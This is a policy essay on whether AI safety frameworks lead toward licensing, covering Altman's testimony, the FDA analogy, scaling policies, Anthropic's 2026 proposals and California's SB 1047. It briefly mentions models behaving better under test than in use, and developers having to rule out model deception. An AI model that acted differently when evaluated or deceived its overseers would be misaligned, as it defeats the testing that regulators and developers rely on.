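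Open-source critics such as Jeremy Howard worry more about who ends up with the power. A licence meant to keep a powerful technology away from people who would misuse it also determines who gets to keep it, and governments and large companies could misuse it too. Anderljung and colleagues, who thank Howard for his feedback, concede that regulation can strengthen established firms, and suggest subsidies to help smaller ones comply. Subsidies would help with the cost of applying, but they don't address the deeper worry that officials can refuse a licence.

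Researchers at Stanford raised more practical objections. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that a single AI regulator would overlap with the many agencies that already have some authority over AI, and that terms like "dangerous capabilities" have no obvious or neutral definition, so regulators would need clear guidance to apply them consistently. The brief recommends reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight, because these let officials learn about the risks without a large increase in staff. In a law review article, Ho (2024) compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and cautions against heavy regulation before anyone has worked out whether the remedies fit the harms.

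Licensing would also raise legal questions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that equal protection would be only a minimal obstacle and that the First Amendment does not rule out regulation. Due process is harder, because the law would have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. The government could then take that interest away only through fair procedures.

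Brookings, by contrast, argues that licensing is not enough for effective oversight of large language models, especially if it covers only models above some capability threshold, as Altman proposed. Such a rule would not address fraud, bias or bad medical advice from models below that threshold.

### Would an FDA for AI work?

People on both sides of this debate compare AI licensing with drug approval, usually without saying which features of drug approval they mean. Carpenter and Ezell, who examine the comparison in detail, define "approval regulation" as a regime in which a firm must test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and a regulator decides from the results whether the firm may go ahead. They ask whether the conditions that make this possible for drugs also exist for AI, and take no position on whether it is the best way to regulate drugs.

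A drug's molecule stays the same after the FDA approves it, so doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. An AI model is easy to change. Someone can train it further on new data, or build software around it that lets it use other programs, and either change can make it more dangerous. Lawmakers would have to define which changes create a new model that needs its own approval. Regulators may also learn little about the next version from evidence about the current one.

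The FDA also knows who is responsible for a drug, because one company sponsors it, runs the trials and submits the results. In AI, one company may train a model while another puts it into a product and chooses some of the safeguards. The second company affects the risk but often lacks the expertise and access to test the model properly. With open-weight models, there may be thousands of such companies.

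Estimating risk is the most serious difficulty. Researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and can estimate how often a given drug causes it, but nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell borrow the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but cannot say how likely they are. AI may be even harder to assess, because there may be possible harms that nobody has thought of.

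Testers try to cope with this by attacking a model to see what goes wrong, a practice called red-teaming. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the stress tests that regulators use on banks. The tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a bad enough fall in house prices. AI testers can make the same mistake, and a model, unlike a bank, may behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

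Another objection is that licensing would be hard to enforce. Even the FDA struggles to get all the studies it asks for. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for new drugs the agency approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, while AI developers face far less supervision. Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules. And a rejected drug mostly goes unused, but thieves can steal a rejected model, or its developer can keep using it internally. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model, supports this last point.

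The comparison works better in a few respects. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that companies renting out the hardware might notice an unreported attempt. The expense may also keep the number of developers small, and Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation is easier in an industry with few firms. Large firms can afford the staff to deal with a regulator. Carpenter and Ezell observe that OpenAI and Anthropic already had people documenting how they assess catastrophic risks, citing Anthropic's first scaling policy. This partly supports the critics' claim that the frameworks make licensing easier, since a company that follows one is already doing some of the paperwork a license would require.

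The history of the FDA also gives them some support. Carpenter and Ezell recount that in 1906 Congress let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not block them in advance. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and began to require proof that a drug works in 1962. American drug law took about three decades to move from level 4 to level 5 on the scale from promise to permission. Carpenter and Ezell think AI could follow a similar course, in which regulators learn enough from reporting rules and better tests to make approval workable.

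This is not a law of history, and they explicitly deny that there is one. Drug rules tightened after particular crises, and only once pharmacology and statistics had advanced far enough to support the tests. Vaccines had something close to an approval requirement as early as 1902, without a lighter stage first. Other industries have been deregulated. The 1906 law was also a binding statute with real powers, so it is a better parallel for a state AI law than for a company's voluntary policy.

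Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving AI models may not exist yet but could develop. But they see a problem with waiting. Regulators learned about drugs partly from disasters, and if the first AI disaster is bad enough, there may be no opportunity to apply the lesson. This supports strict rules early on, when regulators are least able to write good ones.

### Altman changes his position

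Altman next testified before Congress on May 8, 2025, at a Senate hearing about competition with China. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman answered, according to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Brad Smith agreed and warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels". The leaders of both companies had supported licensing two years earlier.

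Lima-Strong's summary of the hearing slightly overstates Altman's position. Lima-Strong writes that Altman called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release, but Cruz had asked about government approval, and a company can vet its own model without that. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, "some policy is good", but added that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far. His testimony was still a clear reversal on licensing. His tone had changed as well. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, noted that AI safety, which Altman had mentioned dozens of times in 2023, was absent.

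Altman's position may have changed for several reasons. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, includes the guess that he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The mood had changed, since Cruz now chaired the committee and wanted to remove obstacles to AI. Commercial interest could explain both positions. In 2023 a licence might have protected OpenAI from American start-ups, but by 2025 the concern was Chinese rivals, which an American licence would slow much less than it would slow OpenAI. Altman may also simply have changed his mind.

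By late 2026 Altman was warmer towards government again. In September, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that he called the Trump administration's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process" and said that closer contact with governments would matter more as AI advances. He had reason to be polite, since he was speaking to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes the government's AI testing centre. That same month, OpenAI's guideline on safety cases for training went further than anything Altman told the Senate in 2025. But a company can write such a document and welcome a voluntary review without wanting the government to have the power to refuse it a licence.

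## Did the authors of the frameworks intend them to become law?

The people who designed the first safety frameworks wanted governments to build on them, and mostly said so at the time. They did not ask for licences, but some of them described rules that would be hard to enforce without something like a licence, so not asking for licences does not prove that they didn't want them.

### The designers' plans

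The nonprofit METR, known in 2023 as ARC Evals, first proposed the frameworks and called them "responsible scaling policies" (scaling means building more capable models). Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes voluntary policies as "a testbed for processes and techniques" that later regulation could adopt. METR hoped for rules that would require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and would restrict a model "when that's the only way to contain the risks".

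METR also explained how this might happen. Several companies would adopt policies within months, outsiders would criticise the policies, and the companies would learn from trying to follow them. The tested practices, and the people who had carried them out, would then be valuable to regulators. METR did not expect regulators to copy the policies as written, because outsiders would probably want higher standards than companies set for themselves. Still, METR's account comes close to the critics' second premise, that the frameworks supply a template for regulation.

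Anthropic's ambitions were more modest when it published the first policy that September. It hoped to give "useful inspiration to policymakers" and compared its policy with the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before they sell a product. This comparison doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted licensing, because American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, while an aircraft maker needs the Federal Aviation Administration to approve a new design. Governments also influenced the policy from the start, and its first version credits "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States.

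Paul Christiano, the researcher whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind scaling policies, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that adopting such policies "increases the probability of effective regulation". He would have had "significant reservations" about them if he had expected the opposite. He thought the policies would show regulators what companies already do and make it more acceptable to say that AI development needs serious precautions.

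Christiano also thought governments should already be acting, perhaps by requiring extra protective measures "before training larger models than those that exist today". He expected some of these measures to take a long time, so such rules would often cause temporary pauses. He did not say whether he meant a development licence, where an agency must confirm that the measures are in place before training begins, or an ordinary legal standard, where each company judges that for itself and answers for mistakes later.

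Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, went furthest. In October 2023 he called scaling policies "pauses done right", because a good one sets conditions for ending a pause as well as for starting one. He hoped governments would see the companies' policies working and use them "as a basis to enact hard regulation". Under that regulation, developers of models that might be able to seize control from humans would eventually have to show that they understood the models' inner workings well enough to rule out deception, or stop scaling.

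If a government agency graded that test, it would be a licence to continue development, which is level 5 on the scale from promise to permission. Hubinger's post is therefore the best evidence from 2023 that someone who worked on a framework wanted the kind of rule the critics fear. The evidence is limited because he was giving his own view, presented the sequence as only one way that things could go well, and did not say who would grade the test.

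### The fear that frameworks would replace law

Many safety advocates feared the opposite, that companies would use the policies to keep racing and delay regulation. Wasil (2023), in *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI*, argued that governments should manage catastrophic risks, as they do with nuclear plants. He pointed out that the policies relied on tests that did not exist yet. He also predicted that a company would break its policy if it feared a rival was only a few months behind.

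Wasil's first choice was a worldwide cap on the computing power used for training, and his second was a licensing agency that could forbid development and deployment until a company had shown that its system was safe enough. He thought voluntary commitments could help but should not "distract us from what we need", so at least one person who openly wanted licensing thought the frameworks might hinder it.

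Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, expected companies to lobby for a weak version of the policies. He thought policymakers would accept it because it implied they did not have to choose between safety and progress. He wanted every scaling policy to carry a warning that it was not a recommendation for public policy. He especially disliked a clause METR had suggested, which lets a company keep scaling if less careful rivals would otherwise pull ahead. He argued that every company thinks it is one of the careful ones, so the clause would cancel the commitment.

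On October 26, 2023, METR edited its page because readers worried that it seemed to present the policies as a good substitute for regulation. The page now says that METR does not intend them as one, "now or in the future". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the same position in November. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), he called scaling policies "a prototype" for regulation. He did not want Anthropic's own policy "literally written into laws", but hoped governments would take the best parts of each company's policy and build "testing and auditing regimes", which would be milder than licensing.

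The two sides disagreed mainly about how a weak first rule affects the chances of a stronger one. Campos thought there was too little time to correct a bad rule before models became dangerous. Defenders of scaling policies replied that AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators new opportunities to do so. In effect, the defenders hoped that weak rules would lead to stronger ones, as opponents of licensing warn, while the safety critics doubted that they would.

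### Karnofsky's timetable

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, gave rough dates for the move from voluntary promises to law. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he calls the frameworks' threshold rules "if-then commitments". He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial stake in the company through her.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Under his rule, if the model would give this person a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 percent, its developer should not release it until determined users reliably fail to get such help. The developer should not store the model unless terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. Karnofsky wrote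 the rule so that either a company or a regulator could adopt it.

In September 2024, he expected more organisations to publish commitments of this kind over the next year or two, followed by formal industry standards and outside audits. He thought governments could start to regulate perhaps two years or so after he wrote, based on commitments that had proved practical. It was probably too early, in his view, to make companies follow any specific commitment, but he wrote that in the long run "AI developers should be regulated more strictly than how they would regulate themselves."

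Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes the original aim in stronger terms. He had reasoned that if many developers adopted a safeguard, regulation could more easily require it, or "gate AI development or deployment on it". Such a gate sounds much like a licence, though companies could also be responsible for checking their own compliance. Karnofsky says that this was his own thinking and not necessarily METR's, and he was describing it more than two years later. He had hoped that governments would treat the voluntary policies as a minimum if they had the will to regulate AI strictly. If they didn't, the policies might be the best protection available.

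### Asking for transparency

In 2025, Anthropic asked legislators for rules much milder than licensing. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in 2023 and 2024 the company could not tell what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. It backed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and then Illinois's SB 315 in early 2026, and argued for a federal transparency standard.

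Amodei adds that Anthropic and other safety advocates had been promoting measures that "preserve optionality, tee up a fast reaction in the future", such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on jobs. This clearly supports the critics' claim that Anthropic saw mild laws as preparation for stricter ones. But he also says that evidence about the risks, provided by the disclosures, was supposed to justify the next step. Legislators could then write rules aimed at the most worrying risks. Under this plan, reassuring evidence would not have justified stricter law.

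Other developers did not move steadily towards stricter regulation. OpenAI and Microsoft had turned against licensing by 2025. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Amodei, suggested in early 2026 that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. That is a reason to want rules that bind every developer, but those rules need not require a licence.

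### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the part of its policy that most resembled a licence, the commitment to pause. Under the new version, Anthropic publicly grades its progress towards its goals, writes regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, has outsiders review those reports.

One reason Anthropic gave was that its tests had become hard to interpret. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Even a large laboratory trial was inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, and this uncertainty weakened its case.

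Anthropic also blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate". Government action had been slow, and safety discussions had made little progress at the federal level. This mattered because Anthropic thought it could not by itself achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models. It cited a RAND report, which found that no developer could yet protect model weights from the most capable state attackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

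Anthropic nevertheless claimed a success in the announcement. California, New York and the EU had started to require developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic wrote that encouraging such rules was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do". GovAI likewise describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for these laws. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, so its account is better evidence of what it wanted than of what persuaded legislators.

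Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the work on the new policy, wrote that law had not come close to requiring developers to pause or adopt specific, ambitious safeguards. He said lawmakers cared a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry, and found it much easier to require something companies already did. If he is right, legislators will tend to copy the least burdensome parts of the frameworks, which makes the frameworks a poor route to licensing unless developers first get used to waiting for permission.

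Karnofsky's main complaint was that the old policy had design flaws. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down while its rivals continued. Karnofsky felt great pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. Because he had known about the lack of regulation for some time, he did not think it was the main reason for the revision. Semafor reports a simpler commercial reason from an Anthropic executive, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

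Some safety advocates felt misled. In online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another, who had defended scaling policies in an earlier post, said that the plan had always depended on turning them into regulation, and that this was now "extremely unlikely". Wasil's warning about competition proved largely right, although Anthropic rewrote the commitment before it had to break it.

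### Asking for a power to block

Anthropic continued to seek stricter law. In its February announcement, it promised proposals for a "regulatory ladder" of policies that tighten as risks increase, and in June 2026 it asked for much more than transparency. Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here", citing the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to find security flaws in software. He wanted regulation modelled on the FAA, with compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and government power to block or reverse a release.

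The detailed proposal, by Anthropic (2026), covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on their risks every six months, and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic lists several ways to give an agency power over dangerous models. The agency could act if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator lacked independence, qualifications, time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

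The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that legislators could bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, or require it to go to court for each remedy.

This is a blocking power, at level 4. The proposal uses the word "licensing" only for the evaluators, so it is milder than Amodei's comparison with the FAA suggests. The FAA approves aircraft designs in advance. The power also applies to deployment, not training, although Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* (2026) reports that Anthropic separately called that month for an option to slow AI development.

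Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said the CEO's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that they would revive the charge that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance. The size thresholds would exempt small companies, but a start-up would lose the exemption if it grew into a serious rival, as it would have under Altman's 2023 proposal.

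### How far the intention went

The designers intended voluntary frameworks to lead to regulation. METR, Christiano and Anthropic all publicly described that path in the autumn of 2023. The documents do not show that they also intended licensing. Hubinger came closest in 2023, with a test that developers would have to pass before they could continue scaling. Among companies, Anthropic came closest in 2026, one level short of a licence.

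Anthropic's proposal would create much of what a licensing agency needs, including qualified evaluators, standard reports and officials with the authority to act on them. One more clause, requiring developers to wait for the agency's answer, might be enough to turn it into a licensing law.

Public statements are imperfect evidence of what people want. METR had a reason to avoid talk of licences, because it designed scaling policies to appeal to people who thought it was too early to worry about AI. But OpenAI, Microsoft and several senators had supported licensing in 2023, and safety advocates who wanted stronger rules were attacking the designers, who could easily have answered them by endorsing a licence. None of them did, which suggests that the designers either did not want one or had not decided.

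In June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps relatively soon, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures than a power to block releases. He did not say what those measures would be, but nuclear regulation relies heavily on licences. He also argued against adopting such measures before the danger appears, so his policy would lead to licensing only if models became much more dangerous than they were when he wrote.

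## Was California's SB 1047 a licensing bill?

California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have made much of what companies promise in their frameworks a legal duty. The version that passed that August was not a licensing bill. A developer could have trained and released a model without anyone's permission, though a court could have ordered the developer to stop. A June draft came much closer to requiring a licence.

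Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody knows how California would have enforced it. Much of the dispute was about wording that changed several times, and critics and supporters were sometimes describing different drafts.

### Which models the bill covered

The passed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on market prices for cloud computing. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, estimated that the most advanced models at the time used about a tenth of the computing power in the first threshold.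 The bill would therefore have covered few models at first, or none.

From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which were adjusted only for inflation. *Guide to SB 1047*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, points out that the agency could in practice have exempted models but not added them. The price of computing was falling, so the $100 million minimum would soon have been the stricter limit.

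Andreessen Horowitz disagreed that start-ups were safe from the bill. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) wrote that several start-ups it had funded had raised well over $100 million to train models, which is a fair point about the richest ones. The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations. But their developers had trained those models from scratch, and that lower threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. The firm was right that the draft it read set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but the legislature added the $10 million minimum later that month.

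### What developers had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The developer also had to write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol had to set out tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the conditions for a shutdown and a procedure for changing the protocol itself. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer then had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and follow it.

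The tests were for "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar gravity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. OpenAI's framework covers some of the same dangers, but the bill's damage threshold was hundreds of times lower.

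Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model, or a modified copy, would cause or materially enable such a harm. The same rule covered the developer's internal use of the model, except for training and testing.

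Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law. A court applying it under SB 1047 would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The voluntary frameworks would have mattered most in the comparison with other companies. If the leading developers had strong protocols, a rival with a weak one would have had a harder time defending itself in court. The legal standard would probably have loosened, though, if all of the leading developers had weakened their protocols.

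The bill required a senior officer of the developer to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's release and every year after that. From 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. It had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify customers who could train a covered model. No company framework has an equivalent rule, because a framework binds only the company that writes it.

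The attorney general could sue over violations. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The state could collect these fines only if the violation had caused injury, property damage, theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. A court could also award damages and issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop.

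| Duty in the passed bill | Counterpart in company frameworks | Level on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety protocol | The framework itself | 1 |
| Report incidents and file yearly statements | Limited, since companies mostly choose what to disclose | 1 |
| Hire an auditor every year | Some outside review, on the company's terms | 1 |
| Follow the protocol as written | The same, but only as a promise | 2 |
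| Protect the model and be able to shut it down | Security measures, and in most frameworks a promise to halt | 3 |
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Safeguards that the company judges for itself | 3 |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | A promise to hold back, again judged by the company | 3 |
| Obey a court order to stop a release | None | 4 |

Most of the bill's duties had some counterpart in the frameworks, but no outside body judged whether companies followed the frameworks. Senator Scott Wiener used the resemblance to argue that the bill was mild. His office said in a statement that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), Wiener wrote that the testing that companies already did would substantially meet the bill's requirements.

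This is fairly good evidence for the critics' claim that legislators turn voluntary promises into law, but weaker evidence that the bill was modeled on the frameworks. Wiener had published a detailed outline of the bill in September 2023, the same month the first framework appeared. "Commitments" may also have meant the broader promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which other supporters cited. The bill and the frameworks probably came from the same discussions, and the companies' promises then made it harder for them to say that the duties were impossible.

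### How the bill changed

The version Wiener introduced in February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was considerably stricter. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from many of the other duties.

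A developer that could not rule out the danger could still train the model, but it had to write and follow a protocol, and to refrain from training if an unreasonable risk remained. It also had to implement all applicable guidance, including the safety practices of companies with comparable models. This requirement might have made one company's voluntary practices compulsory for its rivals, which is close to what critics of the frameworks fear.

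A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have received the certificates, charged fees for them, issued safety standards and advised the attorney general. This looks a lot like a licensing agency, but the Division could not have refused anyone permission, and a developer could have gone ahead once it had filed its certificate.

In June the Assembly committee proposed removing the safety determination, by then called the "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers had to decide a model was safe before training it, but could not test it until it was trained. The committee agreed that the rule made little sense. The Chamber also said the rule would prevent the training of frontier models altogether, which was an overstatement because developers could train without the exemption.

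The same committee added the closest thing to a licence that the bill ever contained. From January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor before using or releasing a covered model, and the Frontier Model Division would have decided which auditors qualified. Yet according to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI".

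That was true in the narrow sense that no official would have approved each model. A private auditor would have done that instead, under the Division's supervision. As at level 5, the developer could not have released the model without approval, in this case the auditor's signature. A developer that failed with one auditor could have tried another, which is not possible with the FDA. But if the Division had been slow to accredit auditors, every release would have been delayed.

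The certificate seems to have disappeared within weeks. a16z's letter of August 2 quotes a later draft in which developers only had to "retain" an auditor. The passed bill kept a yearly audit, but a developer could release a model without an audit report, or with a bad one.

The last large set of amendments, in August, removed the Frontier Model Division and gave a few of its tasks to an existing agency and a nine-member board. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury, limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with the more familiar duty of reasonable care.

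The rules on injunctions, by contrast, became stricter for developers. February's version let the state fine a developer before anyone had come to harm, but a court could grant an injunction, including an order to delete the model, only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The passed version applied that condition to fines but not to injunctions. Wiener had assured developers in May that the attorney general would have to prove an imminent threat before stopping a release, but the final text did not contain that safeguard.

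This change matters more to the question of licensing than the ones that made the bill milder, because an injunction, unlike a fine, can keep a model off the market. Officials could not have used this power on their own, since a judge would have had to find a violation and decide that an order was appropriate.

### The objections and the replies

Y Combinator, an investor in early-stage start-ups, organised an open letter against the bill, and more than 140 technology companies signed the letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Fortune (2024) quoted a letter in which a16z warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI". Wiener told the magazine that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

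Midha, the a16z partner who called the bill regulatory capture, complained more specifically in the same interview that developers would have to prove that nobody could ever use their models for the listed harms. He compared this to holding a car company responsible for every accident in a car that its driver had modified, and wanted "zero liability at the model layer". His complaint has some force against the February version, which asked developers to rule out dangerous abilities. It doesn't apply to the passed version, which required developers to take reasonable care and did not make them responsible for every misuse.

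The venture capital firm a16z raised a good objection to the bill's perjury penalty. Company officers would have had to swear to the size of risks they could only estimate. Their lawyers would have told them to list every conceivable danger, and the state would have learned very little from the certificates. Wiener replied that perjury means deliberate lying and that honest mistakes are not crimes. The legislature settled the dispute by removing the penalty.

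Open-source developers worried most about the shutdown rule, because they can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Wiener said that the rule applied only to copies in the developer's possession. The firm's lawyers answered that the draft did not clearly say so. Their objection was reasonable, because the draft's definition of a shutdown listed "a covered model" without mentioning who controlled it. The August text limited the definition to models controlled by the developer.

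The bill still posed a harder problem for open models, because the original developer had to consider what people might do with modified copies, unless somebody spent enough on fine-tuning to become the responsible developer. A company that published its weights would therefore have had to be confident about the model's safety on the day of release. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, said the bill would "shackle open-source development" (Kohler, 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and argued that releasing open models can cause irreversible harm.

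Wiener answered the charge that he was creating a licence by saying that he had considered one and turned it down. Transformer's *Wiener*, a report on a public meeting about the bill, says that advocacy groups had pressed him for harsher rules and that he rejected a licence to train models. So critics were right to suspect some pressure for licensing. That pressure did not persuade Wiener, the most important legislator on the subject, in 2024, but his refusal could not bind anyone who wrote a later bill.

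### Does a vague standard work like a permit?

The bill's opponents could argue that it would have worked like a licensing requirement, even if they didn't call it one. In an interview with Wiener, Piper (2024) asked who decides whether a risk is unreasonable, and said that many people in Silicon Valley did not trust regulators with that discretion. Wiener began his answer by saying that the bill required no licence, which is true but doesn't remove the worry about regulators' discretion.

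Suppose a developer thinks its finished model is probably safe but can't be sure a judge would agree. If it guesses wrong, the attorney general may get the model withdrawn, and after a disaster the developer may owe damages far larger than any fine. The state also publishes guidance about proper safety measures. A cautious developer would follow that guidance as if it were law, show its test results to the attorney general's office before release, and wait until the office seemed satisfied. The state would then have a de facto licensing system.

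This is a stronger argument than the critics usually made. In its letter, a16z made part of it, noting that courts and regulators often use official guidelines to decide what is reasonable even when the guidelines aren't binding. a16z was discussing a proposed committee on open-source AI that was not in the passed bill. But the same concern applied to the passed bill, because a state agency would have issued guidance every year and developers would have had to consider it.

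Wiener's best reply was that California law already requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. If a vague duty of care amounted to a permit, every company that sells lawnmowers would already be operating under one. This answers the objection about vagueness alone, but negligence law mostly applies after someone has been harmed, so the attorney general's explicit power to seek an injunction before any harm would have added substantially to existing law. The firm's lawyers also pointed out that contracts between software companies and their customers often block negligence claims over purely financial losses.

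Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports a more practical answer from Ari Kagan, who advised Wiener on AI. He said the attorney general's office had "very limited capacity" and would look only at extraordinarily important cases. Developers could therefore have released almost every model without its review, whereas a licensing agency would have made them wait for approval.

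Unlike a permit system, SB 1047 gave companies no procedure for asking whether they could go ahead. It also offered no guarantee to a company that did everything expected of it, since a good protocol was "relevant but not conclusive". A very cautious company might have preferred a licence for that reason, but a bold one would have found the bill much less of a burden because it could release a model first and defend the decision later.

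It is hard to say how many developers would have been that cautious. They already face uncertain liability under negligence law yet release new models every few months, so vagueness alone doesn't seem to deter them much. The threat of an injunction might have deterred them, especially from releasing open-weight models, and some companies might have kept such models closed. That would have been a real drawback of the bill, but developers would have been holding back because they feared liability, not because they were waiting for official consent.

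The argument does show that level 3 and level 4 rules can be more burdensome together than separately. Companies have less to fear from a vague standard if the state can only fine them after an accident, and less to fear from a blocking power if the law specifies exactly when officials may use it. SB 1047 combined a vague standard with a blocking power, though it left the final decision to a judge.

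### Anthropic, OpenAI and the veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, though the bill gave large AI companies an opportunity to push for licensing if they wanted it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Kohler adds that OpenAI considered the bill's national security concerns a matter for the federal government. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill".

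Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked Congress for an agency that could revoke a developer's licence. His company's position in 2024 did not strictly contradict that request, since he had asked for a federal agency and this was a state law. It is still some evidence against the theory that OpenAI was seeking strict rules to shut out competitors. However, the bill would have exempted most small firms, so it would have done little to shut them out.

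Anthropic first sent a "Support if Amended" letter, and Mowshowitz writes that many of the August changes, including some that weakened the bill, followed Anthropic's suggestions. Anthropic then gave the amended bill measured support, arguing that AI could become seriously dangerous in as little as one to three years and doubting that Congress or the market would deal with the risk in time. The company most closely associated with safety frameworks thus helped produce a version with no Frontier Model Division and fewer penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. Some safety advocates thought this version was too weak.

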